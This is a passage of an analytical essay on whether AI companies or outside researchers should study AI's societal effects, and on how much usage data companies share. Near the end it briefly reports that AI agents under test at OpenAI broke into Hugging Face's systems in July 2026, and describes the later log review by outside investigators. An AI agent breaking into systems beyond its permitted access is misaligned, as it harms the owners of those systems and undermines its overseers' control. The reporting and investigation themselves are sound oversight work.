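Private and social value also differ because a company may not count the harm its products do to others. Brundage cites this conflict between private and societal interests as one reason that companies won't necessarily give safety the attention it deserves. He adds that commercial incentives encourage some kinds of safety, but that it would be irresponsible to rely on them for risks that are new, spread out, or unlikely but very large. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Matuschak complains that the essay never discusses the incentives of the company, its founders, funders or staff, all of whom he expects to face strong pressure to speed up AI development. A company can therefore choose research topics that serve the public poorly, even if it is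 right that it needs frontier models.

Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein offered another explanation in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (2008). In their model, scientists like to choose their own line of research and will accept lower pay for that freedom. A firm can direct them to the most promising line, but it has to pay them more. The extra pay is worthwhile when an idea is close to producing something valuable, so early research belongs in universities and later research in firms. If they are right, part of the pay gap between professors and company researchers exists because professors accept less pay in exchange for freedom, and isn't a sign that universities are failing.

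They divide research by stage, not by topic. Open-ended work on how AI might change friendship or politics would fit a university, but so would a lot of speculative alignment research, which companies do anyway, perhaps because it needs compute. Academic freedom also means nobody can order professors to take up the topics companies leave. This may help explain why the leading universities in the count by Strauss and colleagues gave the risks of deployed models only a slightly larger share of their work than companies did. A government statistics office, by contrast, can assign its staff to a neglected topic, so "outsiders" may be too broad a category for deciding who should do what.

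### Why people might trust an outsider more

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for over six years, as its head of policy research and then as senior adviser on AGI readiness. He explained his departure in 2024 partly by saying, "The opportunity costs have become very high". He didn't have time for all the research he thought important, and he believed some of it would have more impact if he did it outside the industry. He also found it hard to publish on everything he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed what it put out. He considered some limits on publication reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policy, but he felt the limits had become too much.

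He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and that "people are right to question policy ideas coming from industry" because of the financial conflicts of interest. He thought working outside was better more often for policy research than for safety and security research, which is close to the division of labor implied by comparative advantage. But he also wanted some people inside OpenAI to push for good policies, and independent researchers to work on safety.

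This is one person's friendly account of one company. Brundage thanks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among others, for comments on a draft, and still recommends OpenAI as a place to work. There had been sharper conflicts over publication. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman had criticized Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticized the company.

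Outsiders aren't always more believable, however. If a company reports that its chatbot makes people lonelier, readers have more reason to believe it than if a rival or a campaign group does, because the finding hurts the company. Outsiders are more believable mainly when a finding helps the company. Brundage gives the example of people in the industry saying that policymakers should hurry because of the speed of AI progress. Others often dismiss this as hype, and he hoped that they would take the same warning more seriously from an independent researcher.

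It is also unclear whether the need for trust gives outsiders a comparative advantage. If readers discount half of what a company publishes about jobs, the company has to do twice as much work for each finding they accept. But readers may also discount half of what it publishes about the safety of its models, which would double the work for both kinds of research and leave the ratio between them unchanged. The need for trust is a reason to leave societal questions to outsiders only if people distrust companies more on those questions than on technical ones. They might have good reason to, since other researchers can often try an alignment method on a different model but can't repeat a study of private conversations. But a company's claim that its own model is safe is no easier to trust than such a study.

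The argument from trust is therefore mostly about who should judge a company's products, and it does not justify withholding data. Outside auditors are more credible than a firm's own accountants, but only because they can see the firm's books. If a company wants outsiders to study its effects because they are more credible, it has even more reason to give them the records they need.

Brundage knew he would have less information after leaving. He thought enough was public to make the case for urgency, but he described outsiders as behind on other subjects. People inside frontier companies had seen for some time that models could perform better when given more computing power to answer a question, not just more training, but public analysis of the policy implications had only recently begun in earnest. OpenAI offered his next project money, API credits and early access to models, and OpenAI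 would have no right to review the research before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or make people think it had.

### Where outside money should go

Funders have a reason to care about companies' priorities even if they have no opinion on comparative advantage. Delaney and colleagues argue that a funder who ignores what companies are likely to study may waste money duplicating their work. They suggest that outsiders should make different bets from the companies, so that the field has more than one way to succeed. Two of them, Delaney and Guest, say in a related article, *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, that governments and philanthropists should fill those gaps.

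This is advice to funders, not a defense of companies. It assumes that companies leave some topics alone because they have little to gain from them, which could be true whether or not anyone else can study those topics cheaply. Delaney and colleagues also developed it for technical safety research, not for research on jobs or relationships. *We have no science of safe AI*, from the European think tank CFG, argues that governments must lead even on safety science because the industry is unlikely to prioritize it. If that is right, companies can't excuse their neglect of societal questions by pointing to how much safety research they do.

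A funder who wants to fill gaps has to predict where they will be. The forecast that companies would neglect model organisms, for example, would have misled any funder who relied on it. The money wouldn't necessarily have been wasted, because an independent second study is worth having when the first finding comes from a company with a stake in the answer. The advice to avoid duplication therefore conflicts to some extent with the argument about trust.

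Relying on donors can also replace a company's priorities with those of a few foundations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says that much of the charitable money for AI safety comes from it and its main partner. It thinks other donors could very likely find important gaps to fill and could correct its blind spots. Many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source.

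Another objection is that charities and taxpayers would be paying to study harms from products that make money for someone else. A government could avoid this by charging AI companies a fee and letting an independent body choose the studies, much as drug companies in the United States pay fees toward the official review of their drugs. The researchers would still need company records for some studies, and could get them only if the company agreed or the law required it.

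## Which societal questions need information only a company has?

Only some societal questions require company records, so the category is too broad for deciding whether companies or outsiders have the comparative advantage. The table below sorts narrower questions by the information they need. Several are simplified from lists that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published. The losses in the last column are rough judgments.

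| Information needed | Example question | Who can answer it now | What outsiders lose without the company's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records and law | Could the law on abandoned ships apply to AI agents that run without human oversight? | Lawyers and legal scholars | Almost nothing |
| Surveys and official statistics | Are employers hiring fewer junior staff for work that AI can do? | Statistics offices and economists | Little on whether hiring fell, more on whether AI caused it |
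| Ordinary use of the product | Does a chatbot agree with users who are plainly wrong? | Anyone with an account | Some, because invented conversations may not resemble real ones |
| Usage data | Which tasks do people hand over to AI entirely? | The company, for its own product | A lot, because they depend on people's memories or on volunteers' chats |
| Experiments on live users | Would a less flattering chatbot make its regular users less dependent on it? | The company, though outsiders can run smaller trials with volunteers | A lot, especially if the effects are small or slow |
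| Records of the company's internal AI use | How much is AI speeding up the development of new AI? | The company | Nearly everything |

### Where company data fall short

Even the largest sets of usage data leave out much of what people want to know. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, sorted about 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products, from two weeks in April 2026, by occupation and task. They found some AI use in occupations that account for about 88% of American jobs, but in the median occupation with any use, people used AI for only 21% of the tasks. The records couldn't show whether anyone saved time or got the job done, and the team says the data reveal little about whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring. A government with payroll records is better placed to study hiring.

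Usage data can also be misleading about what matters to people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions and found that data analysis made up about a third of researchers' sessions with Claude. But the scientists it surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Someone with only the session records might have concluded that AI was already helping most where scientists needed it most.

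Each company also has data mainly on its own customers. Google's findings broadly match earlier research from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google* (2026), except that Anthropic reported more automation. Claude's users may hand over more of their work, or the two companies may classify conversations differently. An outside body with both sets of records could find out, but neither company can alone.

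Microsoft can observe AI use on an unusually large scale because it makes Windows. According to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), the company estimates AI use from activity on more than a billion Windows devices, and puts the share of working-age adults using AI at 26.3% in the United States and 59.4% in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft has to adjust for devices it has no data on and for differences in internet access. A government survey could cover every kind of device, but it would depend on people noticing and remembering that they had used AI.

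Companies have an advantage even in surveys, which outsiders can run without permission. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer, and nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries took part. Few universities could reach so many users in a week. But a survey of Claude users leaves out people who avoid Claude.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers about 2,000 users and comes closer to what only a company can study. People's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. A university could give people the same questionnaire, but it would normally have to ask them how much they used Claude, whereas Anthropic has usage records. Neither method shows whether AI use changes people's wellbeing or whether people who already feel well use AI differently. An experiment that changed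 the product for some users but not others would be better evidence, and only the company can run one.

Outsiders are most dependent on companies for information about AI's role in building AI. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Outsiders couldn't have calculated these figures from public information, though governments would want them if AI development were speeding up. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes any frontier developer could produce the same measure from its own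 data and have a third party validate it.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic argues that being inside a frontier company is an advantage in societal research generally. In March 2026 it launched the Anthropic Institute, an internal research group that it said has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute. It combines the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, with the Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams.

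The institute had around 30 people at launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Early on, it hired Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. The economist Anton Korinek joined on leave from the University of Virginia. The university loses his time, but he may be able to do research at Anthropic that he couldn't do in Virginia.

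In May 2026 Anthropic published the institute's agenda, which refers to the claim in *Core views on AI safety* that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. Anthropic wrote that "the same logic applies" to research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society. Each of the agenda's four areas contains some questions that depend on company records and some that don't, although Anthropic doesn't sort its questions by the information they need.

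| Area | A question that needs company records | A question that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Economic diffusion: who adopts AI, and what it does to jobs and growth | How concentrated is AI use in a small number of firms? | What can we learn from populations in which paid work was scarce or optional? |
| Threats and resilience: new dangers, and how to prepare for them | Are people using AI tools for surveillance, and how? | What would an emergency hotline for an AI crisis look like? |
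| AI systems in the wild: how AI changes the people and institutions that use it | How do the written principles behind a model affect its behavior in actual use? | Which existing laws could govern autonomous agents? |
| AI-driven R&D: AI's part in research, including research on AI | How fast is AI research speeding up? | Who should have the power to slow it down? |

The same logic therefore applies to only part of the agenda. A lawyer who studies abandoned ships would gain little from working at Anthropic, except perhaps early knowledge of what AI agents will soon be able to do.

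Anthropic's second reason to do societal research in-house is that the findings can change what the company does. An outside researcher can publish the same findings but can't make the company act on them. Anthropic expects the institute to influence its decisions and to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose mission is to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team's findings already lead to changes in Claude's behavior.

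In the agenda, Anthropic also promises to publish more detailed figures, more often, from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI across the economy. It promises research on where society most needs to prepare for new security risks, and more information about how AI has sped up its own work. Outsiders can apply for a funded four-month fellowship with the institute's staff. Most of the promises have no dates, and Anthropic says it will keep revising the agenda, but the September figures on Claude's share of research were the kind of information it had promised about its own work.

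Anthropic now publishes a fair amount about society, so it is hard to argue that the company as a whole leaves societal questions to others. In December 2026 its *Research* page listed 30 posts from Societal Impacts and 28 from Economics, compared with 50 from Alignment and 35 from Interpretability. These numbers aren't comparable with the count by Strauss and colleagues, which ended in March 2025, because a post can be anything from a short note to a large study.

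### Similar groups at other companies

OpenAI's economic research has broadened. When OpenAI appointed Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor, as its first chief economist, it described his subject as growth, jobs and the effects of building AI infrastructure. In June 2026 the team's ten priority questions also covered household decisions, teaching, the people who don't benefit from AI, and public services. Another question was whether AI makes markets more concentrated and businesses more dependent on platforms, and findings on that could hurt OpenAI. The team's stated scope therefore doesn't avoid every awkward subject, though it doesn't show what the team is free to publish.

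The team also does internal work for the company. OpenAI's *Senior Economist* advertisement gave its purpose as shaping "both internal strategy and the global conversation around AI and economic growth". A later *Economist* advertisement, listed under Finance, offered $266,000 to $385,000 a year plus equity, in line with the earlier estimate of an economist's cost.

Google's chief economist has a team that advises on business decisions, deals with regulators and does research, according to the World Economic Forum's *Fabien Curto Millet* profile. Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* publishes work on jobs, productivity and expertise, and is hosting the MIT labor economist David Autor for three years. Google DeepMind, which contributed to the ATLAS study, was hiring a chief AGI economist in January 2026, as Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026)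 reported. Google DeepMind said the economist would simulate economies after AGI and study who would hold power and resources in them. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* described an earlier position that also covered law, health and education.

Microsoft's think tank, the AI Economy Institute, studies work, education and productivity. Frank Nagle, Microsoft's chief AI economist, also holds a research post at MIT. Meta doesn't seem to have a comparable public group. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* describes only teams that build language models or do long-term AI research, but Meta may employ economists outside its AI division or do societal research that it doesn't advertise.

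These groups also study questions that don't need company data. A simulation of the economy after AGI doesn't require chat records, and neither does the review of evidence on worker retraining that Anthropic published with David Roodman, an independent researcher. Anthropic has also published three scenarios for the economy, described in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). In the most extreme one, AI does almost all knowledge work and the economy grows by 15% a year. University economists could write scenarios like these. Companies may want such research for their own planning or to influence policy, but comparative advantage doesn't obviously explain why they do it.

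The groups also mostly study economics. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is unusual in listing people's reasoning and relationships among its main subjects. Other companies may study these things without a named group for them. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that it was studying emotional reliance this way.

### How missing data change the comparison

In the worked example, the company had the comparative advantage once the university needed more than 20 months for the labor study. A lack of company data can make the study take that long, but a moderate loss of quality might not. Suppose the university can do a survey in the usual five months, but the survey is half as informative as a study with company records. Two such surveys would match the full study and take ten months, so the university should still do the work. The company would have the advantage only if a survey were less than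 a quarter as informative.

Combining weak studies often doesn't produce a strong one, though that calculation assumes it does. If people misjudge how much they use a chatbot, surveying twice as many of them won't correct the error. No amount of outside research could replace a company's records of its own AI use. In such cases, comparative advantage favors having the company do the research, however busy its staff are with alignment.

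If only a company has the data needed to study a question, and it neither studies the question nor shares the data, specialization is a poor explanation for its silence. Outsiders have no comparative advantage in studying the question without the data, so the company can't say that they are handling it. The company may be avoiding the question, but it may also be protecting its users' privacy, may have done the research without publishing it, or may think the answer isn't worth the expense. Its silence on subjects unrelated to its work, such as the law on abandoned ships, needs little explanation.

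Addiction and relationships with chatbots are the two subjects missing from the behavioral papers that Strauss and colleagues counted. Outsiders can interview people about both, but the best evidence would probably come from companies' usage data and experiments on live users. These are therefore among the topics that comparative advantage gives companies the least reason to leave to outside researchers.

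### Supplying the data and leaving the analysis to others

A defender of specialization can reply that a company needs only to supply the data. The company may have the comparative advantage in collecting records, and a university economist in working out what they mean for wages. Readers may also trust the economist more.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this arrangement. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups designed studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed it. Anthropic's reason was that the studies companies publish often answer the companies' own questions instead of outside researchers' questions.

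OpenAI's program gives each project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant. The visiting researchers or their assistants have to do the hands-on analysis, because OpenAI doesn't want its own economists doing custom work for each project. This reduces the work OpenAI takes on by sharing information. OpenAI lists 14 researchers or teams in the first group. They can't see conversations and have to coordinate publication with the company.

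The reply works for these projects, but it defends a company only on questions for which the company actually supplies the data. It also assumes that preparing data is easier to separate from analyzing it than it is. For the ATLAS study, Google's software summarized each conversation, discarded the full text, grouped similar summaries, and dropped any group with fewer than ten users. These steps protect privacy, but a researcher who received only the finished groups couldn't reread a conversation to check whether the software had mistaken a hobbyist for a mechanic. A serious harm that affected only nine people might not appear at all. Outside researchers therefore need some say in how the company prepares the data, as the groups in Anthropic's pilot had when they designed their own studies.

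Experiments on live users are harder to hand over because the company has to run them, though outsiders could design them and analyze the results. To study a company's internal records, outsiders might have to work inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its employees'. With that access, they could check for themselves how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads.

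## How much usage data do AI companies share with outside researchers?

OpenAI and Anthropic share usage data with outside researchers, but almost only in aggregate. Anyone can download some of their figures, and a few dozen selected researchers can get figures for their own projects. None of these programs lets outsiders read users' conversations. Outsiders got closer to raw records when OpenAI let investigators review logs from its own AI agents after an incident in July 2026.

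| Form of access | Who gets it | What they see | What the company can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public downloads (OpenAI Signals, Anthropic Economic Index) | Anyone | Totals and shares that the company chose to calculate | Nothing |
| Joint studies | Academics who work with company staff | Aggregate results | Everything, since its staff are co-authors |
| OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange | Researchers whose proposals OpenAI accepts | Approved usage data, but no conversations | Accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and context |
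| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | Three groups that Anthropic chose | Aggregate answers to their own questions | Privacy, help with misuse, confidential information and accuracy |
| Review of agent logs | Investigators invited by OpenAI | Records of what AI agents did in one incident | OpenAI could redact information |

### Figures that anyone can download

In February 2026 OpenAI launched Signals, a set of regularly updated statistics on how people use ChatGPT. The statistics cover countries, age groups and topics, and include an estimate of how much use is for work. OpenAI (2026) also sorts messages by whether people are asking for information, having ChatGPT do something for them, or expressing themselves. Anyone may reuse and adapt the data if they give credit, under the license described in *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

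OpenAI strips identifying details from the messages, has software classify them, and publishes figures only for large groups. It also adds random noise to the results, a technique called differential privacy. A calculation is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. For example, to release a count of users with ε = 0.1, a standard method adds or subtracts about 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of a million, but it would make a count of 15 useless.

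An economist could use Signals to compare countries' ChatGPT use with their job statistics, but couldn't find out whether people who use ChatGPT for job applications also talk to it about loneliness unless OpenAI had published that combination. Signals also leaves out users who say they are under 18 or who have opted out of having their data used for training. The first release covered only consumer accounts, but OpenAI now has a separate Enterprise Signals dataset on use across industries and business functions.

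Anthropic publishes data from its Economic Index on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. *Urania* (2025) mentions a 2025 study that used more than four million Claude conversations to find which economic tasks people do with a chatbot's help. The index and related research also cover differences between industries and effects on productivity. But *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found little in this work on how much control people keep, whether they learn anything, or what goes wrong. Outside researchers can reanalyze a company's figures, but the company has already decided which questions to ask of the conversations.

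### Studies with company staff

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) is a working paper by OpenAI economists and outside academics, including David Deming of Harvard. It covers ChatGPT use from the product's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. OpenAI describes Signals as an extension of this research. For part of the study, the team used a secure system to match a sample of users to public information about their jobs, and the system released only aggregate results. Companies can therefore connect chatbot use to facts about people's lives without giving researchers individual records.

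Some academics go further and join the company for a time. OpenAI lists three professors who work part-time as economists in residence, and three doctoral students as visiting researchers. This gives them colleagues who know the data, but it doesn't help an outsider who wants to study the company independently.

### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI opened its Economic Research Exchange to proposals in June 2026. It gives priority to researchers who have already published on their topic or who have unusual data of their own. It also judges how well a proposal fits its economists' list of priority questions, though it says the list isn't exhaustive. Applicants have less than five weeks to send a three-page proposal, and whoever does the hands-on analysis may have to pass a technical screening.

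OpenAI (2026) announced the first group on August 5. Its 19 members include Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Edward Miguel of UC Berkeley. Most work at American universities, but some are at institutions in Belgium, Britain, France and Japan.

Participants get "approved, privacy-safe" usage data under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asks applicants whether they need data from ChatGPT, Codex (its coding tool) or the API, how detailed the data must be, and whether they want to link it to outside data. Applicants can therefore request much more useful data than Signals contains, though OpenAI doesn't promise to provide all of it.

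OpenAI says participants keep their independence in designing and analyzing their studies. They also have to share intermediate findings with its economists and coordinate publication to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last term is vague enough that OpenAI could use it to ask for a caveat that readers need, or to soften a correct but embarrassing finding. The terms in the call for proposals are preliminary, so the signed agreements may be more precise.

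Each project has to produce something in writing, but a memo is enough, so a project could meet the requirement without a public paper. The shortest projects take two to six months, so even those could hardly have finished before October 2026.

### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

Anthropic's outside researchers depend on a tool that the company built for itself. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it as a way to find patterns in millions of conversations without having people read them. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in several steps:

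1. Anthropic takes a sample of conversations.
2. A Claude model answers the same questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants help with. Each question is called a facet. Simple facets, such as the number of messages, don't need a model.
3. If the answers are in free text, another model converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together.
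4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, or clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats.
5. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster, writes a title and description without private details, and sorts the clusters into broader categories.
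7. A model rates how much private information each description contains, and Clio removes those that reveal too much.

Tamkin and colleagues show these steps with conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. One person asked, in broken English, how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while fine-tuning a language model. Clio summarized the request correctly and put it in a cluster about technical guidance on developing language models. That cluster was part of a category on machine learning, which was part of a broader one called "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The broadest category reveals almost nothing about the person, but also little about what they wanted.

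About 10% of raw Claude conversations contained information that could identify a person or small group. Summarizing the conversations reduced the figure to about 1.5%, and in a test on 5,000 conversations, none of the final cluster descriptions contained such information. These results rely on another AI model's privacy judgments, although that model was right 98% of the time on a test set.

Clio does not offer a mathematical privacy guarantee such as differential privacy. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such guarantees are hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. The difficulty comes partly from the flexibility of these descriptions. OpenAI can add noise to a count of messages about cooking much more easily than to a paragraph describing an unexpected use of ChatGPT. *Urania* proposes a differentially private alternative to Clio, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone might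 extract private information from Clio's results.

### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

In February 2026 Anthropic began working with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. There was no open application. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that the company already knew and trusted these groups and they had expertise its own team lacked.

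Each group wrote its own questions, with technical help from Anthropic. The groups tested them on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers, and could then revise them one last time. After Anthropic's legal and privacy teams approved the final version, the company ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations for each group, all from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary Claude chats, while METR studied Claude Code, the company's coding tool.

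The groups received descriptions of clusters of Claude conversations, the number of conversations in each cluster, and tables showing how the answers to different questions overlapped, but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic staff first checked every cluster and removed or redacted some, which accounted for 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic also withheld all of Oxford's results for one question because it suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading descriptions.

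According to the appendix, Anthropic shared most of the evidence of misuse and held back only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues describe this differently, writing that Anthropic removed conversations "that did not comply with their usage policies". Someone who reads only their paper might think the data contained no misuse.

The groups had about 60 days to analyze the results and write a first draft. Anthropic could review the drafts on four grounds:

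- users' privacy
- information that could help people violate its usage policies
- its own confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of how its tool works. The agreements let the groups publish findings that are inconvenient for the company, though this doesn't settle whether research done on these terms is independent.

Anthropic also released the same aggregate results to the public, so other researchers can check how the three groups interpreted their data, but they can't change the questions and run them again.

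### What the three groups found

Shao and colleagues studied what people use Claude for, who directs the work and what goes wrong. In 72% of conversations, people led and Claude assisted. Claude worked mostly on its own in 18% of conversations, but in almost 59% of those about making slide decks. About half of all conversations ran into a problem, such as an unclear request or an invented fact, and in 79% of these the user actively tried to fix it.

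They also compared 19 countries and found that Claude taught people things at similar rates in all of them. But users more often tried to understand Claude's answers in countries whose governments were better prepared for AI (a correlation of 0.54). With so few countries, this is suggestive at best, and it doesn't show why the countries differ.

Anthropic reports that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. The Stanford figure is 56%, but it covers only the conversations that could be rated for their stakes. The other 34% of conversations contained no task to rate, so about 37% of all conversations (0.56 × 0.66) involved consequential tasks, which is a large share but less than half.

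The Oxford group studied how people's feelings relate to Claude's behavior. In early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These results don't establish which caused which, since Claude may also reply more warmly to friendly users. The group also found that patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a study of ordinary web browsing.

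METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with the time people actually took. Newer models seemed to save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier study of developers, but they could still be consistently biased. If every estimate were twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated savings would still be too high.

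Oxford and METR were still writing up their studies when Anthropic announced these results.

### Errors when an AI model labels the data

In Anthropic's own tests, Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations across 20 topics in the right category, and 84% of a second set about harmful subjects. Staff who read 200 real conversations judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most mistakes involved long conversations about several topics.

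These tests were about topics. According to the appendix, the tool had not been validated in the original paper for questions about Claude's behavior or users' emotions, and researchers shouldn't cite its accuracy figures to support results on those questions. The Oxford study depends on those kinds of judgment.

Shao and colleagues checked each of their questions by labeling 10 WildChat conversations by hand and comparing their answers with a Claude model's. At first the model got 56% right. They rewrote the questions until it got all of them right on the same conversations. That fixed the errors they found, but it doesn't show that the model would always be right on new conversations. The sample was also small. Even on 10 new conversations, a model that was right three-quarters of the time would get a perfect score about once in 18 tries.

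They then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied enough to be useful. They measured the variation with normalized entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. Four of their main questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80. But a model that assigned labels at random would score close to 1, so the scores don't measure accuracy.

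WildChat conversations are also more often casual or creative than Claude conversations. Anthropic found that some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories for Claude conversations. Its own staff normally revise questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews would have made this impractical for outside researchers.

The wording of a question can produce reports of problems that aren't there. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation and don't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will report something. Clio's instructions also favor clear descriptions of harm. As a result, ordinary legal guidance may end up under "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user under "uncritical sycophancy".

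Even a small error rate can distort estimates of rare harms. Suppose 5,000 of 250,000 conversations show unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, and the model correctly labels 95% of these and 95% of the rest. It will flag 4,750 of the real cases, but also 12,250 conversations that are fine. The estimated rate will be 6.8% instead of 2%, and 72% of the flagged conversations will be false positives.

Researchers could correct the total without reading any private conversations if they knew the error rates. In this example, they would subtract the 5% false-alarm rate from 6.8%, then divide by 0.9 (the 95% detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) to get 2%. Authorized Anthropic staff could label a random sample by hand and publish the error rate for each question, much as they did for summaries in 2024.

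K-means can split one behavior across several clusters, and two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, though Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to see what each category contains.

### Agent logs and AI use inside companies

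In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then let outsiders examine records of the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their report covers events from June 26 to July 13. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

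This access was deeper than in the Anthropic pilot, but it was brief, by invitation, and limited to a single incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to have more access, so that they can run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

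Companies also have records of how they use AI in their own work. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they use internally every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The reports would include, for instance, how long the models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

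California's SB 53 already requires companies to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule. But the summaries go to regulators, not researchers. Charnock and colleagues say that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal deployments companies should disclose. They also acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a company's report without access to its models and internal systems.

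### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

It is less clear how much usage data the other large companies share. Google published aggregate results in its ATLAS study, and Microsoft publishes national estimates of AI use, but neither lets outsiders choose the questions. Microsoft also brings outside researchers together through its AI Economy Institute. *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* describes the institute's latest projects, which study how leading AI-using firms are changing work. That doesn't establish whether the researchers get Microsoft's usage data.

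Anthropic believes its pilot was the first to let outsiders run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. If so, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had no equivalent before then, though they may have private arrangements or have started a similar program since.

A company's openness can also depend on the subject. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in 2026 for an assessment of the risks of using them. A company's openness with safety evaluators is therefore weak evidence of what it would give an economist or psychologist.

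### What is still missing

Business use is a major gap in Anthropic's pilot, which included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. This limits what the pilot can show about jobs, since employers may automate work through the API without any employee using a chat interface. OpenAI's Enterprise Signals helps, but its figures are aggregates that OpenAI chose. Participants in the Exchange may be able to get more data.

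Researchers also need to follow the same people over time, especially to study dependence or the loss of skills. OpenAI can do this internally. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. An outsider can read that average but can't check whether the increase was larger among people who had lost a job or a partner.

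Anthropic's pilot sampled conversations rather than users' histories, so when someone gave up on one chat and started another, Shao and colleagues couldn't link the two. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy protections if it supported studies that follow people over time.

Chat records end when the user leaves, so they don't show whether a student passed the exam, a patient saw a doctor or a worker kept her job. Shao and colleagues point out that people may edit Claude's answers after the conversation, so even the share who use them unchanged is uncertain. Linking chat records securely to outside records would help, and the study of ChatGPT users' jobs shows that some links are possible.

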